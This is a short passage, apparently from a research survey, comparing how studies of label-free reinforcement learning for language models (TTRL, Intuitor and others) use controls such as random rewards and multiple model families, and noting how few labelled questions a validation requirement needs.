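| Roy and colleagues | No | No | No | Not in mathematics | Only at 0.5B |
| He and colleagues | No | No | Yes | AIME 2025 only | Yes |

The main results for TTRL and Intuitor cover more than one model family, but they compare the trained model only with the untrained model and with one trained on known answers, so they omit the first two controls. Jin and colleagues included random rewards and kept training after performance began to decline, but all three of their models derive from Qwen.

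Meeting the sixth requirement takes few labelled questions. DiagEvo used only 600 for this purpose, and EM-RL also relied on a validation set.
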